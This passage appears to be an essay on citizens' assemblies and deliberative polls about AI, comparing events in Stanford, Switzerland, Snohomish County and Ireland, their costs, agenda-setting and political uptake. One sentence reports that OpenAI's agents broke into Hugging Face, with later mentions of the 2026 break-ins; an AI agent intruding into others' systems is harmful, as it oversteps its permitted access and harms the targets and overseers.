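Organisers in several countries have brought members of the public together to discuss AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, ran two deliberative polls in late 2025. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the first, which concerned proposals in a Colorado law. Its *People Shaping AI* describes the second, a forum held with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft.

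Citizens' assemblies are smaller and usually longer, and their members write recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on one held at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes another in Snohomish County, Washington State. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) covers a citizens' jury on health care that patients' organisations set up in Ireland.

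| Event | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Irish citizens' jury, September–December 2024 | 24 | AI in health care |
| Stanford national poll, October 2025 | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado | Algorithms used in decisions about work, health care and housing |
| Stanford industry forum, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | How AI agents should behave |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, November 2025 | 40 | AI in general |
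| Snohomish County assembly | 40 | How local government should use AI |

The national poll was small, although it had comparison groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans who did not deliberate. If researchers compared only the answers people gave afterwards, the margin of error would be about 9 points nationally and 18 in Colorado. Comparing how much each person's answers changed would be more precise.

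At the industry forum, participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, though they were open to these with safeguards, such as requiring an agent to ask for approval before completing an action. Academics and civil society groups had checked the briefing materials, but the forum treated agents as products that do what their users ask, more or less well. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a rule about asking the customer for approval would do little to prevent that kind of attack.

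The Swiss assembly is more informative about catastrophic risk because its members could choose their own priorities. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people in French-speaking Switzerland, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing to attend for four days. They drew 40 members from the 177, weighting the draw so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics. They could not adjust for other ways in which the 2.5% of invitees willing to attend might differ from the rest.

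On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained the history of AI, how it works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the Swiss parliament talked about regulation, data security and the country's control over its own technology. More experts answered questions on the second day. The participants then agreed on five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

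None of the proposals is about human extinction or superintelligence. Yet 63% of questionnaire respondents had been worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and roughly four in ten chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI as one of up to two priorities for Swiss policy. The assembly came closest in its preamble, where it called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions autonomously and for "a relationship of control rather than dependence".

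The members may have considered losing control of AI and decided that Switzerland could do little about it. But the published programme doesn't include a session on catastrophic risk, so they may have had less information about it than about jobs or data protection. The forum post *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* predicts that AI safety will not come up by default in most assemblies outside a few countries.

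### Did they learn anything?

There is more evidence from these events about how opinions changed than about what people learned. In a questionnaire at the end of the Swiss assembly, 39 members reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. They also rated the organisers as highly neutral. There was no comparison group, and members could have liked the event without learning from it.

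Other studies have found shifts in the same direction. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues ran a deliberative poll, with a comparison group, on the use of AI in public decisions. Participants became more supportive of using AI after learning about particular cases, according to a summary by CDDRL, Stanford's centre for research on democracy. In a Taiwanese deliberation described in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), 53% of participants changed their position on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data. This shows that people were willing to reconsider, but not that their new positions were better informed.

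The Swiss members became more favourable towards AI after four days at an AI research centre. The audience at the Harvard book event became more worried after an evening with a speaker who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Both groups moved towards the views of their hosts. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend and the Swiss group was small, so this could be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to check who wrote the briefing before treating a change of opinion as evidence of learning.

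Organisers can measure learning directly. Belgium's government held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024. Its members were drawn by lot and met over three weekends. According to the report published by Missions Publiques, the organisers gave the panel an AI test and asked about attitudes before and after.

A direct comparison with campaigns would need three randomly assigned groups. One would watch a campaign film, another would only read a balanced briefing, and the last would read the same briefing and spend a weekend discussing it. All three would then take the same quiz and explain the main arguments on each side. If the discussion group did no better than the readers, the discussion, which is the expensive part of deliberation, would be adding little to people's understanding.

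### Forty people or 20 million views

The five events in the table involved 861 people. The first post of Jacob Coxon's resignation thread had 169 million views in five days, or almost 200,000 for each participant in those events. A campaign also attracts more attention in total. Members of the Snohomish assembly spent more than 1,000 hours on their work, or at least 25 hours each. If each view of Coxon's post lasted ten seconds, people spent about 470,000 hours on it. But a reader who spends ten seconds on a post can learn only that someone is worried, not why.

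The costs differ just as much. To use invented figures, suppose an assembly of 40 people costs $400,000, including travel, meals, staff and payments to members. At $20 per thousand views, the same money would buy 20 million views of an advertisement. The advertisement would inform as many people as the assembly if one in every 500,000 viewers learned something true and lasting from it. It could also do much more harm, since misleading one viewer in a thousand would leave 20,000 people misinformed.

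An assembly therefore makes more sense as a way to find out what a cross-section of the public thinks after studying the subject than as a way to teach 40 people. Politicians and other voters can then use the answer. For example, the call to prohibit superintelligence makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for resuming development. An assembly that had heard the best arguments on both sides would be a stricter test of that than an opinion poll, which most people answer without much thought.

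Technology might make deliberation cheaper. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues for a quick worldwide consultation through chatbots, with slower human assemblies to check and correct the result. Her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* mentions that an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in a single week. But people who answer a chatbot's questions don't hear one another's objections. Landemore also notes that current models can flatten differences between cultures when they summarise opinions.

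*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion, and expected it to be worse, if they learned that AI would help to run it. This reluctance depended on their attitudes to AI, so an AI-assisted discussion of AI risk could lose the most worried participants. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, adds that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern such discussions.

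### Who sets the agenda, and who listens?

Organisers choose the question, the experts and the briefing, and these choices can determine much of the outcome. Stanford's national poll was about predictive algorithms, so extinction was outside its scope, even if participants were worried about it. Companies helped run the forum on agents. In Switzerland, members called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL, their host, among the institutions that might receive it. They may well have been right, and the survey had found that the public trusted universities long before the members met. But a sceptic would discount their proposal, just as she would discount a call to ban superintelligence from an assembly organised by MIRI.

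A narrow agenda can also do damage later. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* describes a hypothetical world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s, which concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change was a long-term problem. Politicians might have kept citing that conclusion for years after the evidence had changed. The Swiss assembly and both Stanford polls took place before the break-ins of 2026, so they are already somewhat out of date as a guide to what an informed public would fear.

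Some questions don't suit an assembly. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, another forum post, argues that citizens are well placed to judge how much risk a society should bear and whether institutions have acted legitimately. Diagnosing a technical failure is a job for specialists. An emergency leaves no time for four days of discussion, though an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do during one. On this view, an assembly could say what governments should do while experts disagree about whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%, but it should not try to settle that disagreement.

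In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) think a citizens' assembly independent of governments and AI companies could act as a witness to a slowdown in AI development. They compare companies and governments to hunters who would all do best by catching a stag together, but who each settle for a hare because they don't trust the others to stay at their posts. A slowdown would therefore need independent checks on everyone's progress and a witness that all sides found credible. China and the United States would both have to accept the assembly, which would be hard because each fears falling behind.

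Governments can ignore even a well-designed assembly. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on the climate "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. Colorado narrowed its AI law in 2026, months after Stanford's participants had studied its proposals. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes federal pressure and a lawsuit as background to the negotiations. Companies have a mixed record as well. Landemore advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that funded ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input, and she says it fell far short of what the company's reach could have supported.

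Ireland has had more success with citizens' assemblies. One recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. The Irish parliament's committee on AI has now asked twice for a citizens' assembly on AI and digital technology. The first request was among 85 recommendations listed in SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee made the second in June, and Fine Gael welcomed it in *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
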